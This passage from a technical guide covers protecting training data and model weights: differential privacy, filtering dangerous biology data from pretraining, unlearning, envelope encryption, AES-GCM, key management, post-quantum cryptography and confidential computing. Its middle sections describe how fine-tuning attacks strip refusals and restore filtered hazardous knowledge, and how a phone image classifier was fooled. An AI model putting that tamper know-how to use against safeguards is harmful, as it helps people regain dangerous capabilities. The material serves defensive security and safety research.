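| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

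Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training mixture but about twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles and checked individual claims against Wikipedia. For articles on scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although those Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

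The same researchers also fine-tuned an older 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. The share was 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with the stricter ε = 8, which was no better than before fine-tuning. In another test, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it had seen 900 times. The experiment was small and artificial, but the result fits how the method works, since noise that hides a patient's address will also hide a fact found in only a few records.

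For a hospital, it is more practical to start from a public model and apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning on patients' notes. Ramesh and colleagues found that this did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge. Differential privacy then protects only the notes, and anything the public model had already memorised stays in the weights. The hospital should also count all of a patient's notes as one record when it calculates ε. It should not rely on the model to recall rare facts, but could let the model look them up when it answers, with controls on who may see them.

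### Synthetic data and federated learning

Synthetic data is artificial data that imitates real records. A company might have a model write 40,000 imaginary customer calls and train the routing model on those. But the company has to fit the generating model to real calls, and its output can reveal information about the real callers. In the ICO's example, a dataset contains one person who is unusually tall, rich and old. If a similar person appears in the synthetic version, an attacker can infer that the real person was in the original data. Altering the synthetic records enough to prevent this may make them too unrealistic for training.

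The best reply to this objection is to train the generator with differential privacy. The same privacy guarantee then covers all its output, however many records the company generates. Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that the generator may get more facts wrong, which matters less for learning how customers phrase a complaint than for learning drug doses.

In federated learning, several organisations train on their own records and share only gradients, which a coordinator combines into one model. Ten hospitals can train a model this way without pooling their notes, so there is no central dataset to steal. The shared gradients can still reveal personal details, because they are calculated from the notes. Hospitals can reduce this risk by clipping the gradients and adding noise, or by using cryptography that shows the coordinator only the total. Every hospital also usually receives a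 copy of the model as it improves, which increases the number of places from which the weights can be stolen.

### Deleting what training leaves behind

By the end of training, the company may have the original export from the call system, the cleaned transcripts, a tokenised version, several test sets and copies at a labelling contractor. The tokenised files contain only numbers, but anyone with the model's public vocabulary can turn them back into text. Training programs may also write training examples into their logs when an error occurs. Once the model is in service, it produces new logs containing customers' questions, and these can become the next training set without anyone deciding that they should.

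The ICO accepts that organisations sometimes need to keep training data for debugging, or for retraining when better methods appear. Without it, a company may also struggle to investigate a complaint that the model treats some customers unfairly. The company could keep a small sample and a description of how it built the dataset, and delete the rest. Anything it archives should have a deletion date and a separate encryption key.

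OWASP advises updating the training set whenever someone deletes or corrects a record in the source system. The company may therefore need to keep a few identifiers that it never gives the model, so that it can find a customer's calls when the customer asks to have them removed.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers of advanced models sometimes leave out data that could give a model dangerous capabilities. A paper on making a virus more infectious may contain no personal details, but a model trained on it could help someone build a weapon. Leaving such data out extends minimisation beyond personal data, and it protects the public more than the people in the data. It also matters if the model is stolen, because a thief who has fine-tuned away its refusals still has to teach it anything it never learned.

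To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of technical terms to find documents that might concern biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms, or 8.4% of those in the main training stage. A weaker filter passed some of the suspect documents to a small classifier, which cleared many of them for training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

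The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood.

That is less than it sounds, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would find good material harder to get than computing time, and mention that the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, an important gap now that models routinely search the web. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive language, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

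Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

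General ability did not drop significantly. But the model had little knowledge to begin with, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what was removed. They also found that the classifier with the best score on artificial examples was not the best at filtering real data. When they added it as a second check, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly. Developers should therefore judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered data.

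Labelling is the weak point of this approach. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the harmful material but removed over 8% of the data. Only 44% of what it flagged was harmful. If that precision held across the whole corpus, more than half of the removed data, or about 4.5% of the corpus, was harmless. The paper also describes an alternative in which developers concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a chosen set of weights and then delete those weights. One such method still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled.

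Removing individual words instead of whole documents is another way to lose less. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After they hid medical tokens from their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

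However, starting with much less knowledge does not make a model proportionally slower to relearn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and measured how much medical text it took for a filtered model with a billion parameters to match an unfiltered one.

| Treatment | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
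| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million tokens |

For the last treatment, they interrupted normal training every 50 steps to take one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This multiplied the text needed by 20, to 2.09 million tokens, but somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of biology. The larger amount is still only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, so a thief with suitable text could finish quickly. The method also requires the developer to keep and use the documents it has filtered out. A sorted collection of dangerous papers would itself be worth stealing, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

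The strongest challenge to the *Deep Ignorance* result came in October 2026 from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but let it learn the fine-tuning questions about as fast as the unfiltered model. They conclude that the filtered model's original advantage may have come largely from the form of its weights and not from the missing knowledge. Their attack was short, with three runs per model, and on new questions the filtered model still scored 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%, a gap that could be chance. They also proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, because a model can learn most of the groundwork from harmless data.

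Filtering is still worthwhile for a model that may leak or that its developer plans to publish. It takes little computing, makes the model less useful to people who do not know how to fine-tune, and forces those who do to find the missing material. The evidence no longer supports treating it as a strong barrier against a skilled thief.

### Why unlearning is a weaker substitute

Unlearning means altering a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It appeals to developers who find a problem after training, because retraining a large model is expensive. Most methods either make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text or disrupt its internal processing of that text, with the aim of leaving its other behaviour unchanged.

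However, the knowledge usually remains in the model after unlearning. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, unlearning increased the effort needed to relearn it by only about half. O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the best methods, circuit breaking, failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A customer fine-tuning the model for a legitimate purpose could therefore undo the protection by accident. Models trained on filtered data did not regain the missing knowledge in the same test.

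Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous passages supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. So there is a case for using both, although no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passages.

Unlearning is no more dependable for private records. The company has to know exactly what the model should forget, which may mean keeping the record it promised to delete. Every checkpoint and backup saved before the unlearning still contains the original knowledge. The reliable remedy is to remove the record and retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on it. That could mean repeating months of work for a trillion-parameter model, but may take only hours for a small adapter. Developers can plan for this by using sensitive records only in fine-tuning, which is faster and cheaper to repeat than the initial training.

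## How are model weights encrypted at rest?

Developers usually protect a checkpoint with envelope encryption, which means they encrypt it with one key, then encrypt that key with a second one kept in a more secure system. The cipher is so hard to break that a thief will normally look for a way to use the keys or for an unencrypted copy. The protection therefore depends mostly on where decryption happens and who can request it.

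### Envelope encryption, step by step

The key that encrypts the weights is called the data key. The master key encrypts only data keys, which engineers call wrapping them. It stays in a key management service or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and never releases it. For the example model, the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* works roughly like this when the training program saves a checkpoint:

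1. The program generates a random 256-bit data key on its own machine.
2. It encrypts the 2 terabytes of weights with that key.
3. It sends the 32-byte data key to the key service, which wraps it with the master key and sends back the result.
4. It stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the plain data key from memory.

Loading the model reverses this:

1. A server reads the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped key from storage.
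2. It identifies itself to the key service and sends the wrapped key.
3. The key service checks that this account may use the master key, logs the request, and returns the plain data key.
4. The server decrypts the weights into memory and erases the data key.

Keeping the wrapped key next to the file looks careless, but a thief who takes both still can't open either without the master key.

The main reason for using two keys is the checkpoint's size. Google's key service accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request, so encrypting the whole checkpoint there would take about 30.5 million requests. With a data key, the service handles only the 32 bytes of that key. One master key can also protect many data keys, so the developer has few keys to guard closely and one place to see who used them.

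The weak point is that the unencrypted data key leaves the key service. An intruder on the server can copy it while the weights are loading, and a 32-byte key is much easier to smuggle out than 2 terabytes of weights. The intruder would still need the encrypted file, but might get it from a poorly guarded backup.

### Splitting the checkpoint into pieces

Google Cloud recommends AES-256 in a mode called GCM. AES scrambles only 16 bytes at a time, so GCM handles longer files by using AES to produce a stream of random-looking bytes, which it combines with the weights. AES generates each 16-byte block of the stream from the key, a 32-bit counter and a nonce, a number (normally 96 bits) that must never repeat under the same key. CryptoSys' *AES-GCM authenticated encryption* explains that the output is encrypted data of exactly the same length as the original, plus an authentication tag. The tag,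 usually 16 bytes, lets the loader detect changes.

The counter limits how much data one nonce can cover. docs.rs' *Struct Gcm*, the documentation for one version of the software, gives the limit as

(2^32 − 2) blocks × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

or about 68.7 gigabytes. Beyond that, the counter would start again and the stream would repeat. (A widely used internet specification allows one byte more, which RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017) lists as a reported mistake.) For the example checkpoint,

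2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 68,719,476,704 ≈ 29.1,

so the program has to split it into at least 30 pieces, each with its own nonce.

Splitting the weights into thousands of small pieces works better than using the largest pieces allowed. A loader should not use decrypted data until it has checked the piece's tag, which it can do only after processing the whole piece. With the largest pieces, a server would have to hold 68.7 gigabytes of unchecked weights. If each piece is 64 megabytes, there are 31,250 of them. Many processor cores can then process pieces at once, each server can fetch only the part of the model it needs, and a damaged piece can be fetched again on its own. A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for every piece add only 875,000 bytes in total.

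Repeating a nonce is the worst mistake a developer can make with GCM. Two pieces encrypted with the same key and nonce share the same stream S. If the original pieces are W₁ and W₂ and the encrypted ones are C₁ and C₂, then

C₁ = W₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = W₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = W₁ ⊕ W₂,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The stream has cancelled out. Suppose a hospital encrypts a public model and its own fine-tuned version in this way. A thief who copies both files can download the public weights, W₁, and calculate the private ones, W₂, without any key. Reuse can also let an attacker forge tags. Gueron (2026), in *DNDK-GCM*, accordingly describes the possible result as a severe compromise of both confidentiality and integrity.

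The simplest way to avoid this is to create a new data key for every checkpoint, number its pieces from 0 to 31,249, and use the numbers as nonces. If a save fails halfway, the program should start again with a new key, because the weights may have changed in the meantime.

Keeping count reliably can be difficult, so many systems choose nonces at random instead. In that case, NIST limits each key to 2^32 encryptions, at which point the chance that any two nonces match is about one in 8.6 billion. Within that limit, one key could cover about 137,000 checkpoints if they are split into 64-megabyte pieces, but fewer than nine if the pieces are 4 kilobytes.

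A tag by itself reveals changes inside a piece, but not whether a piece is missing or in the wrong place. GCM can also include unencrypted information when it calculates the tag, so the program can add a label such as "checkpoint 812, piece 7 of 31,250". When loading, the server calculates each tag with the label it expects at that position. If an attacker has swapped pieces 7 and 8, both checks fail. If the last thousand pieces are missing, the server can detect that it has fewer than 31,250.

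NIST is revising its GCM standard. It plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which are easier to guess, and has considered a version that doubles the lengths of the nonce and the counter. The resulting 64-bit counter would let the example checkpoint be encrypted in one piece, although splitting it would still be useful. NIST (2026) was taking comments until the end of July.

### How long does decryption take?

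Decryption adds little to the loading time if several processor cores share the work. For example, if one core decrypts 2 gigabytes a second and storage delivers 10, about five cores would keep up. These speeds are assumed, and real ones vary widely between machines.

- Reading the checkpoint takes 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 seconds.
- Decrypting it on one core takes 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
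- Five cores can decrypt 10 gigabytes a second, which keeps up with the storage.

The number of cores needed is the storage speed divided by the decryption speed of one core. A server with 32 spare cores would spend most of its time waiting for data and would finish in a little over 200 seconds with or without encryption. Developers should measure decryption speed on their own hardware, especially on small devices, because a processor without built-in AES instructions can be many times slower. Speed may matter more when saving, because a checkpoint for resuming a run can be several times larger than the weights alone, and training sometimes pauses until the save finishes.

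### Disk, storage service or application

A developer can encrypt a checkpoint in three different places, which give very different protection.

With **disk encryption**, the drive or the operating system encrypts everything it writes. Once someone has unlocked the disk, the system decrypts files for any program allowed to read them. Disk encryption commonly uses a mode of AES called XTS, which leaves no room for authentication tags, so it doesn't reliably detect tampering.

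With **storage-service encryption**, a cloud company encrypts each file when it arrives and decrypts it when someone with permission requests it. Google Cloud does this by default with keys it manages. Customers of some of its services can instead control the master key in their own key management account or supply their own key.

With **application encryption**, the developer's own program encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, so the storage company never has the unencrypted weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides software that does this with a new data key for each message it encrypts.

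| Threat | Disk | Storage service | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen drive | Stops it, if the key is elsewhere | Stops it | Stops it |
| Leaked storage credential | Does not stop it | Stops it only if the user also needs permission to use the key | Stops it, unless the credential also gives access to the key |
| Rogue storage administrator | Does not stop it | Does not stop it with default keys; may do if someone else controls the key | Stops it, unless the administrator can also use the key |
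| Malware on the serving machine | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The second column is the least predictable because storage services handle customer-controlled master keys differently. Some check whether the person requesting the file is allowed to use the key. Others use their own permission to unwrap the data key for anyone who can read the file, so encryption doesn't stop someone with a leaked credential. A developer can test which applies by trying to download the weights from an account that has permission to read the storage but not to use the key.

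Application encryption also stays with the file when someone copies it. If a researcher copies a checkpoint from an encrypted disk to a laptop, the operating system decrypts the data as it reads the disk, so the weights arrive unencrypted unless the developer's program had also encrypted the checkpoint.

The drawback is that every tool that uses the weights must be able to fetch the key and decrypt them. Researchers may find this inconvenient and save unencrypted copies instead, which defeats the purpose. Disk encryption is still worth keeping because it adds little overhead and also covers temporary files and crash reports, which may contain decrypted weights.

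None of the three stops malware on the serving machine, which needs the plain weights.

### Why disk encryption satisfies a checklist

An organisation can often pass an audit with disk encryption alone. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, requires AI models and their training data to be encrypted at rest. It leaves encryption strength and key management to the organisation's own policies, and does not specify the layer at which to encrypt. Similarly, M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, recommends in its *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025) that weights be stored encrypted "on disk" when they are not in use.

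But a remote attacker doesn't take the disk. Only seven of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND lists involve unauthorised physical access, and disk encryption can't block all seven, because some involve planting a device on a machine that is switched on. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each route. But the breaches at Fireworks AI and Hugging Face both involved credentials, and a stolen credential that works on a running system gets past disk encryption.

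RAND's own requirements are more demanding. At SL1 it accepts 128-bit encryption, but at SL2 it asks for 256-bit encryption and decryption keys that require authentication, such as a password or a security device. The aim is to protect the weights with cryptography as well as software access rules. Disk encryption that unlocks for every program when the server starts does not appear to meet that requirement. An auditor would learn more by asking for a list of the accounts that can obtain decrypted weights, then testing whether an account that shouldn't have access can obtain them.

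### Who may use the key

The developer should divide access so that no ordinary account can both copy the weights and decrypt them. One arrangement uses three roles:

- Storage administrators manage the encrypted files but cannot use any keys.
- Key administrators decide who may use the master key, but cannot unwrap data keys or read the storage.
- The serving program can read the files and unwrap the data key, but cannot change anyone's permissions.

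If an attacker had a 2% chance of taking over each of two administrators' accounts in a year, and the takeovers were independent, the chance of taking over both would be 0.04%. In practice they are rarely independent. Many companies have a few administrators who control the whole cloud account and can give themselves any role, so these people need the closest supervision.

RAND's SL3 measures include approval by more than one person for sensitive interactions with the weights. A developer can require a second person to approve exporting weights, destroying the master key, or changing who may use it. Two people can't approve every restart of a service with hundreds of replicas, so the serving program has to get its key automatically. This makes the program's account the most attractive one for an attacker to steal. The developer can limit the account to one model's key and to known servers,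 or require the server's hardware to attest which code it is running before the key service releases the key.

The key service should log every request, including which account unwrapped which key and when. For example, a request for a retired checkpoint's key is suspicious because no running service needs that key. RAND advises keeping records of sensitive interactions in a system that accepts new entries but no edits, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. M3AAWG forbids putting encryption keys in logs, which can happen by accident if a program writes its memory into an error report. A log of key requests doesn't show what happened to the weights after decryption, so the developer also has to monitor the servers.

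### Changing keys, and losing them

Developers replace master keys regularly, and Google Cloud also advises replacing them after a suspected incident. The key service decrypts each data key with the old master key and encrypts it again with the new one. AWS's *About data encryption* notes that this avoids re-encrypting the data itself. For 500 checkpoints with one 32-byte key each, the service would process 16,000 bytes of keys instead of a petabyte of weights.

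Rewrapping doesn't help if the thief already has the data key, because the same key still opens the file. The developer then has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key. Old backups may also contain data keys wrapped under the old master key, which can still unwrap them until someone destroys it. Google Cloud says that creating a new data key at every write makes it unnecessary to rotate data keys. That works for files that programs rewrite often, but a finished checkpoint may go years without being rewritten.

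The master key needs its own backup, stored elsewhere. One method splits the key mathematically among five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. This still gives a thief another possible way to get the key. At SL5, RAND rules out any other way to recover a lost key, so an organisation must accept that an accident could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Most organisations are more likely to lose a key than to be targeted by the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, so they should keep a recovery method and practise using it.

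Forgotten research copies can undo this work. At SL2, RAND asks the developer either to prevent stray copies or to search for them regularly. A search for very large files will find a 2-terabyte checkpoint, and probably a 223-gigabyte compressed version. It may miss an adapter with 10 million weights, which takes up about 20 megabytes but could contain most of what a hospital's fine-tuning added. Comparing file hashes with the original's will not find converted or compressed copies, because their contents are different.

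Encryption also gives the developer a quick way to erase a file. Overwriting 2 terabytes in every backup location is slow, and the developer may not know where all the copies are. Destroying every copy of the 32-byte data key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. Backups often include the wrapped data key, though, so the developer may have to destroy the master key instead, which also makes everything else it protects unreadable. A company that fine-tunes models for many customers should give each customer a separate master key, so that it can erase one customer's models without affecting the others. Key services commonly wait several days before destroying a key, in case the request was a mistake. Copies that someone has already decrypted stay readable after the key is destroyed.

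### What signing adds

Anyone with the data key can create a valid GCM tag. Every server that loads the model has this key, so an intruder on one of them could encrypt a doctored checkpoint and give it valid tags. A digital signature prevents this by using two keys. The developer signs the checkpoint with a private key that is kept off the serving machines, and the servers check the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures.

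The developer can cover all 31,250 pieces with one signature. The program can calculate a 32-byte hash of each piece, put the hashes in a list with the model's name and version, and sign the list. The list takes up about a megabyte. The server checks the signature, then checks each piece's hash against the list as the piece arrives. It should also check that the version is the one it was told to load.

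M3AAWG requires a hash to check the integrity of model weights but only recommends encrypting them. It also only recommends signing them, yet it requires every machine that runs a model to verify the signature, which makes little sense unless the developer has signed the model. Without a signature, a hash protects well against accidental damage but poorly against an attacker, who may be able to replace both the file and its hash.

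The developer can sign either the plain weights or the encrypted pieces. A signature on the plain weights remains valid when the developer encrypts them again with a new key, and it works for published models too. A signature on the encrypted pieces lets the server reject a file that fails the signature check before decrypting it, which is useful because some model formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Neither signature shows that a model is safe, because a developer who trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model like any other.

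Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, combined signing with encryption on a small device with no connection to a key service. The model's supplier permanently writes a secret key into the chip's fuses, where only a protected part of the chip can read it. The device's ordinary operating system stores the encrypted model and passes it to the protected part, which verifies the signature, derives the decryption key from the secret in the fuses, and runs the model. Vandenberghe and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the operating system, but excluded invasive attacks on the chip.

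For a product with many buyers, a manufacturer should put a different secret in each device, so that a buyer who extracts one cannot use it to open another device's model file. The manufacturer can still encrypt the model only once and wrap the data key separately for each device. However, a buyer who obtains the unencrypted data key can share it with everyone who has the same encrypted file.

### Quantum computers

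A large quantum computer would do little harm to AES-256. The best general quantum method for finding a key, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search of N keys to roughly √N steps. For a 256-bit key that is

√(2^256) = 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 steps.

At a trillion steps a second, the search would take about 10^19 years. For the 128-bit keys that RAND accepts at SL1, the search would take 2^64 steps, which in theory leaves much less margin. But the steps have to run mostly one after another, so a real attack would be far harder than one would expect from that number alone.

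AI has also found better attacks on AES, but only on weakened versions. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack on one such version, which does not affect systems in use.

Public-key methods, which use one key to lock data and another to unlock it, are the weak point. The older ones, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. A developer storing weights may use public-key methods to wrap the data key, to protect the connection that carries it to and from the key service, and to sign the model. Cloud companies also use them internally. AWS, for instance, describes using elliptic-curve signatures to authenticate commands between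 parts of its key service.

If RSA protects the data key, a thief who copies the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped key today could decrypt both once a suitable quantum computer exists. A recording of the connection that carried the data key would be just as useful if the connection used an older method that such a computer could break. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). If the key service wrapped the data key with AES-256, and nobody recorded the key crossing a vulnerable connection, waiting would not help the thief.

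The delay matters more for some secrets than for others. A developer should be worried if

time needed to change methods + time the data must stay secret > time until the attack is possible.

A frontier model may lose most of its commercial value in three years, but exposing a diagnosis it memorised could still harm a patient after thirty years. Signatures carry a different risk because an attacker who can forge them in the future cannot alter a model that a server loads today. The developer only has to replace the signing method before forgery becomes possible. Replacing it is easy on a server but hard on a device with the old public key built into its hardware.

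### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM, the main replacement for older key-exchange methods, is a NIST standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice problem ML-KEM uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack does not break the standard.

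The number of steps in the attack grows much more slowly than expected as the lattice's building blocks get larger. If the number of blocks stays fixed and each has size n, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n). As n goes from 256 to 1,024, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^100, while an exponential 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^1,024.

These growth rates leave out very large multipliers, so they don't give the actual number of operations an attack needs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and gains strength by using more blocks, so the improvement in growth doesn't apply directly to its stronger versions. Anthropic found no better attack that uses ordinary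 computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without this special structure.

The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but says it is an open question whether improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed key change is a greater danger than the attack.

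On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to these standards, starting with the most critical systems. It also said cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI tools for analysis are improving.

That week the NSA (2026) gave similar advice to operators of US national security systems. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) attributes this partly to AI companies telling the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. A joint statement quoted in *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

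Developers can follow most of this advice with little overhead when storing weights. They can wrap data keys with AES-256 inside the key service, which avoids public-key methods for that step. For the connection to the key service, they can combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. Even the strongest version of ML-KEM adds only a few kilobytes to the exchange, which is negligible beside a 2-terabyte checkpoint.

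## What protects the weights once they are decrypted?

A server has to decrypt a model to run it, so if the customer-service model runs on 200 replicas, 200 complete unencrypted copies exist while the service is running. A language model uses billions of weights for every token, so the server can't leave most of them encrypted, as a database can when it decrypts one customer's record. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted data, but it is usually too slow for large language models.

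Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that serving customers exposes weights more than training does. During training, the weights keep changing on a few closely managed clusters. A finished model can stay unchanged for long periods on rented machines in other companies' data centres, so an attacker who can read only a little at a time can return repeatedly to copy the rest. For a popular model, encryption at rest therefore mainly protects the backups, the retired checkpoints and the stored original.

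### A model on the attacker's own phone

Decrypted weights are least protected on a device that belongs to the attacker. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examines SafetyCore, a service that Google added to Android phones in November 2024. The service contains a small image model that recognises nudity, which the Google Messages app uses to blur such pictures. Running the model on the phone is good for privacy because the pictures never have to leave the device, but it also gives every owner a copy of the weights.

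The researchers, who work for the security company Skyld AI, found the model unencrypted in a standard file format. They converted it to a form that let them calculate how each small change to a picture would alter the result, then made changes that fooled it. Google had stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which saves space but hides almost nothing. The original weight is roughly

w ≈ s × (q − z)

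where q is the stored number, and the file also contains s and z.

Encryption would have made SafetyCore's model file harder to find. But Guyomard and colleagues argue that someone with full control of a phone can wait for the app to decrypt a model, then copy the model as the app passes it to the software that runs it. Only a few programs for running models are widely used, and most are open source, so the attacker knows where to look. An app that downloads the model each time and never saves it has the same weakness. The researchers did not need to do this to SafetyCore, so this is a general argument rather than an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute because the app has to pass on a readable model at some point.

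The solution is to decrypt the model in a part of the chip that the phone's operating system cannot read. In the small-device system described earlier, Vandenberghe and colleagues found that this made each answer take 6% longer, but they tested it with small image models. The system's protected area can also run only one thread at a time, and it limits memory to much less than a large language model would need.

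### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing applies the same idea to servers. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's operator cannot read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a common combination. Intel's TDX protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the graphics processors, or GPUs, that do most of the calculation. For the customer-service model, the steps would be roughly these:

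1. **Measured start-up.** The processor creates the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software never has. It also calculates a hash of the software it loads, which engineers call a measurement.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The GPU provides a signed report of its own.
3. **Policy check.** The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions. Changing one byte of the serving program changes its measurement, so the service refuses.
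4. **Key release.** The service sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. Without that precaution, an attacker could forward another machine's genuine attestation and collect the key.
5. **Decryption.** The virtual machine fetches the encrypted checkpoint and decrypts it in protected memory.
6. **Protected link.** The virtual machine encrypts the weights again for the journey to the GPU. If the model needs several GPUs, they encrypt the traffic between them too.

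Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the key protecting a machine's memory is temporary, so the machine needs another way to obtain secrets that outlast a restart.

The policy matters most when the model runs on a customer's own hardware. In the Microsoft article *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Lahiri (2026) advises developers to verify the customer's system before releasing models or credentials to it. In September 2026, OPAQUE published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which keeps the release conditions beside the model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* adds that the conditions have to handle software updates and expired permissions. The standard is at an early stage. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*,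 Pogorelec (2026) reports that its public demonstration uses made-up attestations instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration can therefore show that the rules work as written, but it can't show that the hardware works.

Companies already sell the underlying technology. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service from the Canadian developer Cohere that is meant to prevent Cohere and its cloud provider from reading customers' data. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can check that it does not log or export anything.

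That check matters because attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets a customer's request run code, an intruder can use it to reach the protected memory that holds the weights. An employee who can add programs to the approved list could add one that exports the weights. The developer should therefore keep the serving program small, restrict what it can send out, and require more than one person to approve a new version.

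The sources also disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted everywhere, including there. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts access to the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, agree. This second account fits Yin and Wang's finding that large multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, which would be surprising if the chip had to decrypt every weight it read. Someone who got past the access controls would therefore find unencrypted weights. Physically probing this memory is hard because manufacturers build it into the same package as the GPU. A server's main memory is easier to reach because it plugs into sockets.

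### What it costs on current hardware

Both teams measured NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of GPUs, and they got quite different results.

| Test | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid: four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid: eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
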